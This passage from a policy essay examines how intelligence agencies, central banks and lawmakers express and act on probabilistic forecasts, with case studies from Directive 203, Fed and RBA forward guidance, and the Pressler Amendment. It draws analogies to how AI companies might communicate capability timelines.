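| Trained people working in teams | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters (the top 2% each year) | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

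With two or three bands, the average losses are higher than the medians, reaching 562% for superforecasters with two bands. These percentages look so large partly because superforecasters' scores were already close to zero.

Using Directive 203's probability bands lost very little accuracy for most forecasters, while using phrases like "we judge" or "high confidence" lost far more. An AI company that called powerful AI by the end of 2028 "unlikely, meaning 20–45%" would reveal most of what its forecasters knew, and much more than if it said "We believe powerful AI is coming".

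Friedman and colleagues also found that forecasters who had an hour of training, worked in teams or had more practice were better able to use finer distinctions. Education and skill with numbers made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for forecasting accuracy, so the analysts Kent called poets could probably have learned to use percentages.

The method understates the harm from vague words in one respect, because it assumes that every reader takes a phrase to mean the middle of its band, whereas Kent's colleagues were 60 points apart on a single phrase. The results are also less certain for AI timelines, because the volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed. Precision helped at every time horizon in the data, but no question ran for many years.

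### How numbers change a decision

Some critics worry that numerical estimates make leaders reckless. A 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iraq left out numbers because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". If numbers create an illusion of rigour, we would expect officials who read them to be more willing to take risks and less interested in further evidence.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this in 2015 on 407 officials at two US military colleges. Most were officers around the rank of colonel, and about a quarter were civilians from intelligence and other agencies. The main group of 208 considered three scenarios: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local security forces. Some read probabilities expressed in words such as "likely", and others read the equivalent percentages. They then rated their support for acting and for waiting to get more information, each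 on a seven-point scale. A second group of 199 officials read only the hostage scenario, and 1,458 people recruited online took the three-scenario survey.

In the main version of the hostage scenario, analysts judged it "likely" (65% in the numerical wording) that the hostages were at a compound in Syria, and "very likely" (80%) that special forces could bring them out alive if they were there. Among the second group of officials, average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Numbers also reduced the online group's support for acting, by 0.45 points across all the scenarios.

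The evidence from the main group of officials is weaker. Their support fell by only 0.10 points overall, which could easily have been chance, although it fell by 0.92 in the same version of the hostage scenario. None of the groups showed the general rise in support for action that the critics had feared.

The researchers don't know why numbers made people more cautious. One possible reason is that readers can multiply them. If there is a 65% chance that the hostages are there and an 80% chance of rescuing them if they are, the raid has a 52% chance of success. That sounds much worse than "likely" and "very likely", and readers were told that the captors would almost certainly kill the hostages if the raid failed.

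Caution can lead to opposite decisions about AI risks. After seeing the same numbers, a company might hold back a risky model, while a minister might wait for more evidence before paying for expensive safeguards.

### Do numbers make analysts overconfident?

People may find it harder to give numbers than to read them. In a second experiment, the main group of officials and another 1,561 people online judged 35 statements about world affairs. Thirty were matters of fact, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and five were forecasts. The researchers told some people to answer in percentages and others to choose from seven phrases, then converted both kinds of answer to the same scale and scored them.

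The officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words. Their estimates were on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 for those who used words, and their most confident answers were too often wrong. Other ways of translating the words into numbers cut the gap in scores to between 6% and 11%. Among the more accurate half of the participants, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

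This result can be true even though making forecasts vaguer made them worse in the tournament study. Limiting forecasters to a few phrases can stop a poor forecaster from claiming 99%, but it can also stop a good one from giving a justified 97%. The tournament data offer slight evidence of the first effect. The median score improved slightly when the researchers rounded ordinary forecasters' most extreme estimates into the lowest and highest of seven equal bands.

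Newer evidence suggests that using numbers is not the main cause of overconfidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses 63,130 judgments by 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. A random share of the answers used words instead of numbers, and these showed much the same overconfidence.

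Errors this large would lead to bad decisions. An official who buys protection against any risk above 20% would ignore a reported 10%, although the true figure in this survey was 32%. Vague wording would have hidden the error, but because the officials gave numbers, the researchers could find it and show them how far off they were. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence.

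The officials answered the survey quickly and alone, whereas real reports go through several rounds of review. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes that found that 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident. An AI company therefore can't assume that its staff's estimates are too extreme or too cautious, and would need to score many of them against outcomes to find out.

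### Probability and confidence at Abbottabad

In the spring of 2011, US officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser report that estimates of the probability that he was there ranged from 30 or 40% to 95%. President Obama complained that the percentages disguised the uncertainty, and treated the odds as about even.

Obama needed a probability that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound and a statement of confidence, meaning how much that probability might change if the agencies kept watching.

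Suppose the advisers' combined estimate is 60%, and count a successful raid as +1, a raid on the wrong house as −1 and no raid as 0. Raiding now is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If another month of watching would not change the estimate, the president has no reason to wait. But suppose the month has a four-in-seven chance of raising it to 90% and a three-in-seven chance of lowering it to 20%. The president could then raid only if the figure rose, so waiting is worth 4/7 × (0.9 − 0.1), or about 0.46. Waiting is better unless the risk of a leak or an escape reduces its value by more than about 0.26. The same 60% estimate can therefore support raiding now or waiting, depending on how much another month of watching could change it.

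Agencies often blur confidence and likelihood. Directive 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, but they can still leave the likelihood out. Friedman, Baker and colleagues point to the 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that President Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". The key judgments used none of the report's own terms for likelihood. Readers couldn't tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less likely than the other agencies did, or thought it was equally likely but had weaker sources.

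### A clear judgment that tied a president's hands

In December 2007 the US government published the main findings of an intelligence estimate on Iran. In the first, the agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. President George W. Bush later wrote in his memoir *Decision Points* (2010) that the estimate "tied my hands on the military side". He could not see how to explain an attack on the nuclear sites of a country that his own intelligence agencies said had no active weapons programme.

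The estimate did not legally oblige Bush to do anything, whereas US law made aid to Pakistan conditional on findings about its bomb. The estimate limited his options because the public could understand and quote its plain statement that the programme had stopped, even without a percentage. In the same document, the agencies expressed only moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted the programme by mid-2007 and noted that Iran was still enriching uranium, but these points received much less attention.

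Bush's account may be partly an excuse, because it lets him blame the agencies for his decision not to go to war, which he might have made anyway. But it still shows why a leader might dislike a clear, reassuring judgment. A published estimate that dangerous AI is at least ten years away could make it just as hard for a minister to defend strict safety rules now, even if the estimate came with caveats about uncertainty.

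### Do people blame numbers more than words?

Jenkins, Harris and Lark found in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* that numbers hurt a forecaster less than words when a forecast seems to fail. We would expect the opposite if analysts avoid numbers for fear of blame. The study told 291 people about an erupting volcano and an expert's forecast that its lava might travel 3.5 km. Some read that this was "unlikely", some that it had a "20% likelihood", and the rest read both expressions in one order or the other. All then learned that the lava had travelled that far.

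The expert lost credibility in every version, but most with "unlikely" and least with "20% likelihood". People also rated the numerical forecast as less wrong. Jenkins and colleagues think this may be because "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, so some readers take it to mean "won't happen", while "20%" reminds them that it might.

The volcano experiment doesn't settle whether vagueness protects people, because it tested "unlikely", which is a fairly committed word. Someone trying to avoid blame would do better with "possible", which fits either outcome and wasn't tested. Numbers also have no general advantage over words. In a similar experiment, 258 people judged a stock adviser, and "unlikely" earned the adviser more credibility than "20%" when the stock didn't rise. With "likely" and "70%", the wording made no difference to the adviser's credibility, whether or not the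 forecast came true.

The best evidence that precision attracts blame comes from comparing numerical ranges with single figures. Jenkins and colleagues cite an experiment by Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic on the risk of a terrorist attack, in which people blamed a forecaster less for a range than for a single percentage. In later experiments by Jenkins and colleagues, ranges did about as well as single figures. An analyst worried about blame might therefore gain something by writing "10–30%" instead of a single percentage, but these experiments give little reason to replace the range with "unlikely".

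The participants in these studies were ordinary people judging a stranger whose career they could not affect. Politicians have power over intelligence agencies and use it after both missed threats and false alarms. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers called this "accountability ping-pong". Critics blamed the agencies first for missing the 11 September 2001 plot, then for reporting weapons in Iraq that did not exist.

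An agency can go from raising false alarms to missing real threats, or the reverse, without getting any better at forecasting. Suppose it is watching 100 threats, each with a 20% chance of being real. If it warns about all of them, about 80 warnings will be false alarms. If it warns about none, it will miss about 20 real threats. It faces an angry inquiry either way. If it reported "20%" each time, the government would have to decide which risks were worth acting on, and a reviewer could later check whether about 20 of the threats had been real. Tetlock and Mellers wanted agencies to score their forecasts this way so that critics from both parties could judge them by their accuracy.

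The agencies did build a system that produced such scores. Marchio records that ODNI launched an experimental prediction market in 2010, in which analysts traded on the outcomes of future events and the prices served as probabilities. The market closed in 2020, even though a 2018 comparison by Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner had found its forecasts more accurate than the probabilities that readers drew from ordinary intelligence reports.

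Analysts' fear of blame probably didn't cause the market to close, since no single analyst has to answer for a market price. Their superiors had more to worry about, because a price that contradicted an official report could embarrass the agency that wrote it. A price also comes without an argument, and officials usually need an argument to defend a decision.

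## Central banks: thresholds and dates that were published and withdrawn

Unlike intelligence analysts, who mostly forecast what other people will do, central bankers also have to decide how much to say about their own plans, because they set the short-term interest rate that everyone else is trying to predict. After the 2008 financial crisis, several central banks published an unemployment rate or a date that they expected to reach before raising interest rates. They later withdrew those thresholds and dates, and in 2026 the new head of the US Federal Reserve stopped submitting a rate forecast.

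### Why a central bank might prefer to be unclear

In *A Theory of Ambiguity, Credibility, and Inflation under Discretion and Asymmetric Information*, Cukierman and Meltzer (1986) modeled a policymaker who wants to stimulate the economy but can do so only when inflation is higher than people expected. The policymaker's priorities between stimulus and low inflation change over time, and the public can't see them.

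Suppose, with invented numbers, that the policymaker chooses 4% inflation in the half of years when it cares most about jobs, and 2% in the other half. A public that can't tell which kind of year it is expects 3%. In the years when jobs matter most, inflation one point above expectations is worth 3 to the policymaker. In the other years, inflation one point below expectations loses it only 1. The average gain is (3 − 1)/2 = 1 a year, even though the public's expectation is right on average. If the policymaker announced each year's priorities, people would expect exactly 4% or 2% and the gain would disappear. In the full model, people slowly work out the priorities by watching the money supply, so the policymaker may prefer to control it loosely because that makes the priorities harder to detect.

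This depends on the public expecting the average. Spanjers argues that ambiguity amounts to a loss of credibility, because a pessimistic public expects too much inflation. If people in the example always expected 4%, the policymaker would gain nothing in half the years and lose 2 in the others, an average loss of 1.

Most central banks became more open from the 1990s onwards, partly because governments that gave them independence wanted explanations in return. In February 1994, the Federal Reserve (the Fed) began announcing its rate decisions on the day it made them. New Zealand's central bank has published a forecast of its own future interest rate since 1997, Norway's since 2005 and Sweden's since 2007.

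Openness also gave central banks more influence over borrowing costs. They set only very short-term rates, but mortgages last for years. Lenders set the rate on a two-year loan at roughly the average of the short-term rates they expect over that period. If the short-term rate is 0.25% and lenders expect 2.25% in the second year, the two-year rate is about 1.25%. A central bank that persuades them the short-term rate will stay at 0.25% can lower the two-year rate by one percentage point without changing the current short-term rate.

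Forward guidance is a central bank's public statement about likely future interest rates. It became especially useful after 2008, when short-term rates were near zero and central banks had little room to cut them. Investors were already paying close attention to such statements. Gürkaynak, Sack and Swanson found in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (2005) that news about the future path of rates accounted for more than three-quarters of the explained movement in five- and ten-year US government bond yields around Fed announcements.

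### Forecasts and promises

A central bank that says rates will stay low may be making a forecast or a promise. *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) calls the forecast Delphic, after the oracle at Delphi, and the promise Odyssean, after Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

A central bank's statement about future interest rates can have opposite effects depending on how people interpret it. If the bank says it will probably keep rates near zero for two more years, a business owner who takes this as a promise of cheap credit may borrow and expand, while one who takes it as a forecast may conclude that the bank expects two more bad years and cancel plans to expand.

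The effects of guidance are hard to measure. On 9 August 2011 the Fed said it expected to keep rates near zero at least until mid-2013, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by about 0.2 percentage points that day. But the Fed had also given a gloomier account of the economy, which could have lowered yields by itself. In *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes since the Financial Crisis*, Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2017) studied how private forecasts responded when Fed announcements moved the rates that investors expected. They attributed the puzzling responses entirely to Delphic guidance, which gives the central bank's forecast without promising a policy. Much of the movement in expected rates remained unexplained, so investors may have believed some promises too.

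Campbell and colleagues point out that a central bank will be tempted to break an Odyssean promise, because the promise commits it to something other than its preferred policy. If the economy recovers early and the bank would normally raise rates to 2%, keeping the promise means leaving them near zero and accepting the risk of higher inflation. The bank gives up nothing by making the promise, so the public has to rely on the bank's reputation.

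Charles Evans, who co-wrote the paper and was then president of the Chicago Fed, wanted to attach numbers to the promise. He proposed keeping rates near zero until unemployment fell below 7% or the outlook for inflation rose above 3%. Campbell and colleagues used a model of the economy to study how such "bright-line rules" could limit the risk to stable prices. Within two years the Fed and the Bank of England had each adopted a version of the idea, and Australia's central bank later combined a condition with a date.

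| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England | Reserve Bank of Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance began | December 2012 | August 2013 | February 2021 (the 2024 date) |
| Condition for considering a rise | Unemployment of 6.5% | Unemployment of 7% | Inflation sustainably between 2% and 3% |
| When the bank expected this | About mid-2015 | 2016 | 2024 at the earliest |
| What happened | Unemployment passed 6.5% in April 2014 | Unemployment passed 7% in the three months to February 2014 | Inflation reached 5.1% in the year to March 2022 |
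| First rate rise | December 2015 | November 2017 | May 2022 |

### The Federal Reserve's 6.5%

When the Fed adopted its threshold, US unemployment was 7.7% and the Fed's main interest rate was between 0 and 0.25%. Its rate-setting committee expected to keep the rate in that range at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5%, the committee's forecast for inflation one to two years ahead stayed at or below 2.5%, and the public's long-term inflation expectations remained stable. These conditions replaced guidance that had named mid-2015, and the committee said they were consistent with that date.

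The commitment applied only while unemployment was above 6.5%. The committee had not said it would raise rates once unemployment fell below that level, and Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, stressed that the figures were thresholds, not triggers, so crossing them would not oblige the Fed to act. Investors could still easily take 6.5% as a signal for the first rise. In December 2013, with unemployment down to 7%, the committee added that it expected to hold rates until "well past" the time unemployment fell below 6.5%. In March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7%, the committee dropped the number, promised to consider a wide range of information instead, and said its intentions had not changed.

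The unemployment forecast had been wrong by about a year, but the Fed had kept its commitment, so withdrawing the figure did little visible harm. One committee member, Narayana Kocherlakota, voted against the new guidance, partly because he thought it made policy more uncertain.

The vaguer wording caused a problem the day it appeared. The committee expected to hold rates for "a considerable time" after it stopped buying bonds. A reporter asked Janet Yellen, the new chair, how long that was, and she said it probably meant around six months. Share prices fell and short-term bond yields rose because investors now expected the Fed to raise rates sooner. The Fed waited nearly 14 months after the purchases ended before raising them.

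### The Bank of England's 7%

Mark Carney became governor of the Bank of England in July 2013. The next month, with unemployment at 7.8%, the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee said it did not intend to raise its 0.5% interest rate at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%.

The committee attached three escape clauses. The commitment would lapse if the committee thought inflation 18 to 24 months ahead was more likely than not to be at least 2.5%, or if people's medium-term inflation expectations were no longer stable. It would also lapse if the Bank's financial stability committee judged that low rates posed a serious threat it could not contain by other means.

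The Bank did not expect unemployment to fall to 7% until 2016, and many people took this to mean that rates would stay at 0.5% until then. But output per worker barely grew, so employers needed far more staff than the Bank had forecast. Unemployment had fallen to 7.1% in figures published in January 2014, five months after the announcement.

None of the escape clauses applied. They covered a surge in inflation, but inflation had fallen to its 2% target and the committee saw no need to raise interest rates. The commitment was about to expire, and the public had no guidance about what would follow. In February 2014 the committee replaced the 7% unemployment threshold with an estimate that the economy had spare capacity worth 1% to 1.5% of national income, and said that future rate rises would be gradual. Nobody can observe spare capacity directly, so outsiders could no longer check the condition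 for themselves.

People who had expected no rate rise before 2016 were right, although the reasoning behind the date had failed. The Bank's next move was a cut in August 2016, and unemployment was 4.3% when it first raised rates. The Bank lost credibility because its signals changed. In June 2014 Carney warned that rates might rise sooner than markets expected, but he soon sounded more cautious. The MP Pat McFadden compared the Bank to an unreliable boyfriend, and the nickname stuck to Carney for years.

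### The Reserve Bank of Australia's 2024

In October 2021, the board of the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) promised not to raise its main rate, then 0.1%, until actual inflation was sustainably between 2% and 3%. It forecast that this would not happen before 2024 in its "central scenario" (reprinted in CEDA's *Australia has a strong hand. Are we playing it well?*). investingLive (2022) dates the 2024 guidance to February 2021.

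The board raised rates in May 2022, at least 20 months earlier than it had forecast. It had arguably kept its promise, since inflation was well above the target range, but many borrowers had remembered the forecast year and forgotten that the promise depended on inflation.

The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance*, published that November, accepted much of the criticism. In a passage quoted by Banking Day, the review said many people had taken the guidance as "a promise", which led to "considerable reputational damage to the Bank". Another passage, quoted by Kadib (2022), said that repeating "2024" had created "a strong anchor point" in public discussion. According to The New Daily (2022), the review also credited the guidance, along with other measures, with lowering funding costs early in the pandemic, when the outlook was dire.

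The board decided to keep publishing economic forecasts and the risks to them, but not to publish a forecast of its own interest rate. Broker Daily reports that the board would consider stronger guidance again when rates were at or near their lowest possible level. Business News' *RBA must learn from pandemic errors* (2022) reports that a parliamentary committee also criticised the bank for poor communication. Philip Lowe, the governor, apologised to people who had borrowed because of the guidance, and the government replaced him when his term ended in 2023.

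The RBA's forecast had a date but no probability. If the board had announced a 70% chance of no rate rise before 2024, borrowers would at least have known that the bank saw a substantial risk of a rise before then. The volcano experiment by Jenkins and colleagues gives some reason to think a number would have helped. The board stopped giving dates instead of adding probabilities to them.

The RBA suffered most, although its error of 20 months was slightly smaller than the Bank of England's, whose unemployment forecast was out by about two years. Australian borrowers had to pay more than they had planned, while British and American borrowers enjoyed low rates long after the thresholds had passed. The RBA's rate reached 2.85% in November 2022. If lenders passed on the whole increase, a household with a variable-rate mortgage of A$500,000 was paying A$13,750 a year more in interest than before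 May. Borrowers' anger at such increases gives a forecaster a reason to leave out the date, even if the forecast is good.

### When everyone relies on the same forecast

The Fed's best-known forecast of its own decisions is the "dot plot", which anonymously shows where each policymaker thinks the interest rate should be in future years. The Fed has published it four times a year since 2012. In *Anchored to the Dot Plot*, Engstrom (2026) found that, at many horizons, these projections had smaller errors than surveys of forecasters, statistical models and several measures based on market prices. But private forecasters kept relying on the projections after they had gone out of date. Engstrom concludes that guidance can make forecasts more accurate on average while slowing people's response to new information.

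A forecast that is accurate on average can still fail badly when conditions change. In December 2021, Fed policymakers' median projection for the Fed's interest rate at the end of 2022 was 0.9%. The rate ended that year at about 4.4%.

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin had warned in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002) that people might give a public forecast too much weight even when it was current. In their model, each trader has a private estimate of the state of the economy, and everyone sees the same public estimate. Traders want to be right, but they also want to act like other traders. The public estimate helps them judge the economy, and it also helps them predict what other traders will do, because each trader knows the others have seen it.

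Let α be the precision of the public estimate and β the precision of each private one, where precision means 1 divided by the average squared error. Let r, between 0 and 1, measure how much traders care about matching each other. Traders who cared only about being right would give the public estimate a weight of α/(α + β). In the model they give it

α / (α + β(1 − r))

Suppose α = 1, β = 10 and r = 0.75. The most accurate weight for the public estimate is 9%, but traders give it 29%. If they used only their private estimates, their average squared error would be 0.10. Adding the public estimate at a weight of 9% would reduce this to 0.091, but adding it at 29% raises it to 0.133, because each trader takes on more of the public estimate's error.

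Lars Svensson's 2006 reply called the original paper "actually pro-transparency" in its title. He showed that publication does harm in this model only if the public estimate is much less precise than the private ones. If the two are equally precise, publishing is better than not publishing, however much traders want to match each other. Raising α to 10 in the example lowers the error to 0.068. A small improvement to an existing public estimate can do harm only if private estimates are more than eight times as precise. Central banks employ hundreds of economists, so their estimates are unlikely to be that much less precise.

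Svensson's reply doesn't address the problem Engstrom found, because the model is static and a forecast in it can't become stale. Updating forecasts more often would address staleness more directly than publishing none.

By the same reasoning, AI companies have little excuse for keeping quiet. Publishing their estimates would do harm only if outsiders had much better information about the companies' systems than the companies themselves. However, the model applies only to honest estimates, and a company with something to sell may exaggerate.

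### What Bernanke told the Bank of England

British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, far above what the Bank of England had forecast a year earlier. The Bank asked former Fed chair Ben Bernanke to review its methods. In *Forecasting for Monetary Policy Making and Communication at the Bank of England* (2024), he found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but that other central banks and outside forecasters had done about as badly. He also found that the Bank's main economic model had serious shortcomings and that some of its software was badly outdated.

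One of Bernanke's 12 recommendations was that the Bank abandon the fan chart, which it had used since 1996. A fan chart shades the likely range of inflation at each future date, which makes it a precise forecast that anyone can check against official statistics. Bernanke thought the charts were hard for the public to understand and added little that the Bank couldn't explain more simply. He wanted the Bank to publish scenarios instead, such as how it might respond if energy prices jumped. He left open whether the Bank should publish a forecast of its own interest rate.

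A borrower can learn more from a scenario than from a fan chart about how the Bank would behave. But nobody can score a scenario that has no probability, and if a bank publishes three different ones, there is a good chance that one will come close to what happens. Bernanke's proposal partly guards against this, because he kept a central forecast and wanted staff to report and explain large errors.

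The Bank accepted all 12 recommendations. In May 2025 it published two scenarios alongside its central forecast. Since November 2025, the minutes of Monetary Policy Committee meetings have included a short statement from each member, so the public can see more clearly who disagrees and why.

### The Federal Reserve in late 2026

Kevin Warsh became chairman of the Fed in May 2026 after criticising forward guidance for years. In June the Fed removed such guidance from its policy statement (Daly, 2026, *Fed Scraps Forward Guidance Under Chair Kevin Warsh*). That month's dot plot had 18 dots for 19 policymakers because Warsh did not submit one (Saphir, 2026, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*). He encouraged colleagues to keep submitting theirs while a task force reviewed the practice, and the projections still appeared in September (Federal Reserve, 2026).

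In an August speech, *In Our Time*, Warsh accepted that guidance had been essential in the financial crisis, but argued that in normal times it discourages policymakers from changing their minds (Warsh, 2026). He also warned of a "hall-of-mirrors problem". If investors set prices by listening to the Fed, the prices it studies to learn about the economy may mostly reflect its own forecast.

The Fed's response to inflation in 2021 is the best evidence for this view. In September 2020 the Fed had said it would keep rates near zero until the labour market had fully recovered and inflation was on track to exceed 2% for some time. It did not raise rates until March 2022, when the latest figures showed consumer prices up 7.9% in a year. Romer and Romer (2026), in *An Early Retrospective on Monetary Policy in the Powell Era*, concluded that guidance "can be a barrier to reacting quickly to changed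 conditions". They recommended careful wording and a high bar for using guidance, which was more moderate than Warsh's advice. Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed's forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, thought Warsh was probably right that the dot plot was more trouble than it was worth.

Adam Posen, president of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, gave a less flattering explanation in an interview for *Warsh’s hawkish turn meets its skeptics* (Mueller, 2026). He said that a central bank that makes up its mind at the last minute, without a consistent record, is "avoiding accountability for your past mistakes". Claudia Sahm, a former Fed economist, agreed that existing forecasts were imperfect but asked Fortune (2026), "what have you got that’s better?"

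Leaving out the dot also spared Warsh an awkward choice. As Saphir noted, President Trump had picked him expecting rate cuts, while half of the policymakers who submitted dots in June thought rates would have to rise that year. A dot showing a rise would have disappointed the president, and one showing a cut would have put Warsh at odds with most colleagues. That may not have been his reason for leaving it out, since he had objected to guidance long before taking the job.

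Investors have still received plenty of signals. In an August speech, Warsh said the Fed had "work to do" unless inflation was clearly falling fast enough. Short-term bond yields rose that day, and the Fed raised rates by a quarter of a point in September. In October Warsh said he didn't believe in guidance outside a crisis. Two weeks later another Fed governor, Christopher Waller, said he was leaning towards a quarter-point rise in December, and that officials should consider half a point if core inflation for October was around 0.3% or higher. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Debate Widens as Warsh Rejects Routine Forward Guidance* (2026), a Bank of America economist thought Warsh's reticence might be encouraging colleagues to speak more forcefully. If so, his reticence has led investors to rely on officials who can't speak for the whole committee.

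The Fed has not decided what will replace the old system. Warsh said in June that he wouldn't be surprised to see a new communications framework by the end of the year. *Way Too Early Takes on the October FOMC Meeting* (Mahedy, 2026) called that timing "a bit ambitious". Mahedy, who has seen the Fed's process from the inside, agreed with Warsh that published forecasts had begun to constrain policymakers, but thought Warsh had handled the changes badly.

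### Where AI companies differ

Central bankers set the interest rate they forecast. The RBA's board could have waited until 2024 to raise rates if it had been willing to accept higher inflation. An AI company can't delay a dangerous capability until a date it chooses, especially if a competitor may reach it first. It controls when it releases a model and when it starts work on a safeguard, so guidance about those decisions is closer to what central banks publish. If a company said it expected to need stronger security "by 2028", the public might take this as a promise that its systems would be safe until then, just as Australians took a forecast about inflation as a promise about their mortgages.

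Central bankers also learn quickly when they are wrong. The Fed publishes projections every quarter, and government statisticians report unemployment and inflation every month. The Bank of England's unemployment forecast looked badly mistaken after five months. A company that forecasts AGI by 2035 may not have to explain an error for nine years, and its chief executive may have left by then. No statistical office measures AI capability with an agreed method, so the company could still argue in 2035 about whether AGI had arrived.

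Vague guidance can hurt a central bank within minutes, as Yellen found when investors reacted to "a considerable time". AI companies rarely face such a quick reaction, because no market price depends as directly on when a model could help someone build a weapon.

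## Laws that force action on an official finding or forecast

The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England chose their own unemployment thresholds, so they could drop them when the numbers became awkward. A legislature can remove that freedom by writing a threshold and a penalty into law. But someone still has to declare that a country or a budget has crossed the threshold, and that person often doesn't want the penalty applied. US presidents have avoided triggering such laws by declining to make the finding, and governments with budget limits have done so by publishing more optimistic forecasts.

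### Certifying that Pakistan had no bomb

In 1976 Congress banned aid to countries that acquired uranium-enrichment technology outside international inspection, and President Carter used the ban to cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan as a supply route to the Afghan resistance. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission* reports that Congress let President Reagan waive the ban from 1981, and that aid came to about $600 million a year.

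Pakistan continued its nuclear programme. According to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, Reagan sent a former deputy director of the CIA in 1982 to tell General Zia ul-Haq, the country's military ruler, that Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" about Pakistan's secret purchasing. Two years later, Senators Alan Cranston and John Glenn proposed to stop aid unless the president certified that Pakistan neither had a nuclear device nor was developing one, which Reagan could hardly have done.

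The law that Reagan approved on 8 August 1985, which became known as the Pressler Amendment, required less. Each year the president had to certify that Pakistan "does not possess a nuclear explosive device" and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk that it would get one. Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* notes that the first is a matter of fact and the second a matter of judgement, and argues that the wording favoured continued aid.

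Much depended on the word "possess", because a country that kept all the parts of a bomb in separate rooms arguably did not possess one. Reagan signed the 1986 certificate on 27 October. *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*, a Washington Post article from that autumn, cited intelligence reports that Pakistan had enriched uranium to 93.5%, high enough for a weapon and far above the 5% limit Reagan had given Zia. One source said Pakistan was "two screwdriver turns" from a complete bomb. A senior official told the newspaper that the administration wouldn't punish Pakistan even if it found a bomb in Zia's basement.

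Before the next certificate came due, US authorities arrested Arshed Pervez in July 1987. Pervez, a Pakistani, had tried to buy a special steel used in enrichment centrifuges and to bribe an official for the export licence. Another law, the Solarz amendment, cut off aid to any government whose agents smuggled American goods for a nuclear weapon. Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) show that officials disagreed over how to respond. Kenneth Adelman, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to invoke the Solarz amendment and withhold the yearly certificate to pressure Pakistan. Secretary of State George Shultz advised Reagan to sign it. His department feared that a break with Pakistan would weaken Reagan in talks with the Soviets about Afghanistan.

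Reagan signed on 17 December, the day a jury convicted Pervez. A month later he accepted that the Solarz amendment applied and simultaneously waived it, on the grounds that cutting aid would be "counterproductive" for American strategic interests (White House, 1988). James Leach, a Republican congressman, had predicted that the amendment would put the administration in such a difficult position that a waiver was "virtually inevitable".

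Reagan defended this policy by arguing that aid gave the United States its best means of talking Pakistan out of a bomb. The record of the talks doesn't support this very well. When an American diplomat told Zia in August 1987 that enrichment had passed 90%, Zia laughed off the charge and said Washington would have to accept his word.

The Congressional Research Service describes the certifications as more circumscribed each year. However, Reagan (1987), in *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*, certified both points in a single sentence, and Reagan (1988) and Bush (1989) repeated that sentence word for word in memoranda with the same title. Any hedging must therefore have been in other documents, and a reader who had only the certificates would have seen no sign of change in Pakistan over those two years.

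In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush told Congress that he could no longer certify that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. All military aid and most economic aid stopped, and 28 F-16 fighters that Pakistan had ordered were still undelivered when Pressler (1995) addressed the Senate five years later. Richard Barlow, a former CIA officer, told the Lokmat Times that the agency's leaders "put their foot down" after a crisis between India and Pakistan that spring, while others in the government still wanted to certify. Barlow is not a neutral witness, because he had fallen out with his superiors over Pakistan. Pakistani commentators said instead that the United States no longer needed their country once Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February 1989. US officials denied this, and Bush had certified once more eight months after the withdrawal.

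The Pressler Amendment's one strength was that aid stopped if the president said nothing. In 1990, officials who wanted the aid to continue could not find anyone willing to sign the required statement of fact.

### Deciding not to decide about Egypt

The US Congress has put a coup clause in its yearly foreign aid laws since 1986, according to *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2021). The clause bars most aid to a government after the military has deposed the country's elected leader. It sets no deadline for deciding whether that has happened, so aid continues if the president says nothing.

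In July 2013 the Egyptian army removed President Mohamed Morsi, who had been elected the year before. The clause would have stopped most of the roughly $1.55 billion a year that Egypt was receiving from the United States. Three weeks later, the Deputy Secretary of State told members of Congress that the administration did not plan to determine whether a coup had occurred (Al-Masry Al-Youm's *U.S. Does Not Plan Decision on Egypt Coup* (2013)). The next day, State Department spokeswoman Jen Psaki said that the law did not require a formal determination and that "it is not in our national interest to make such a determination" (Newsday's *U.S. stance on Egypt coup muddies global promotion of democracy*). In a briefing reproduced in Lawfare's *If You Think You Had Bad Day Friday*, a reporter conceded that this obeyed the letter of the law and asked about its spirit.

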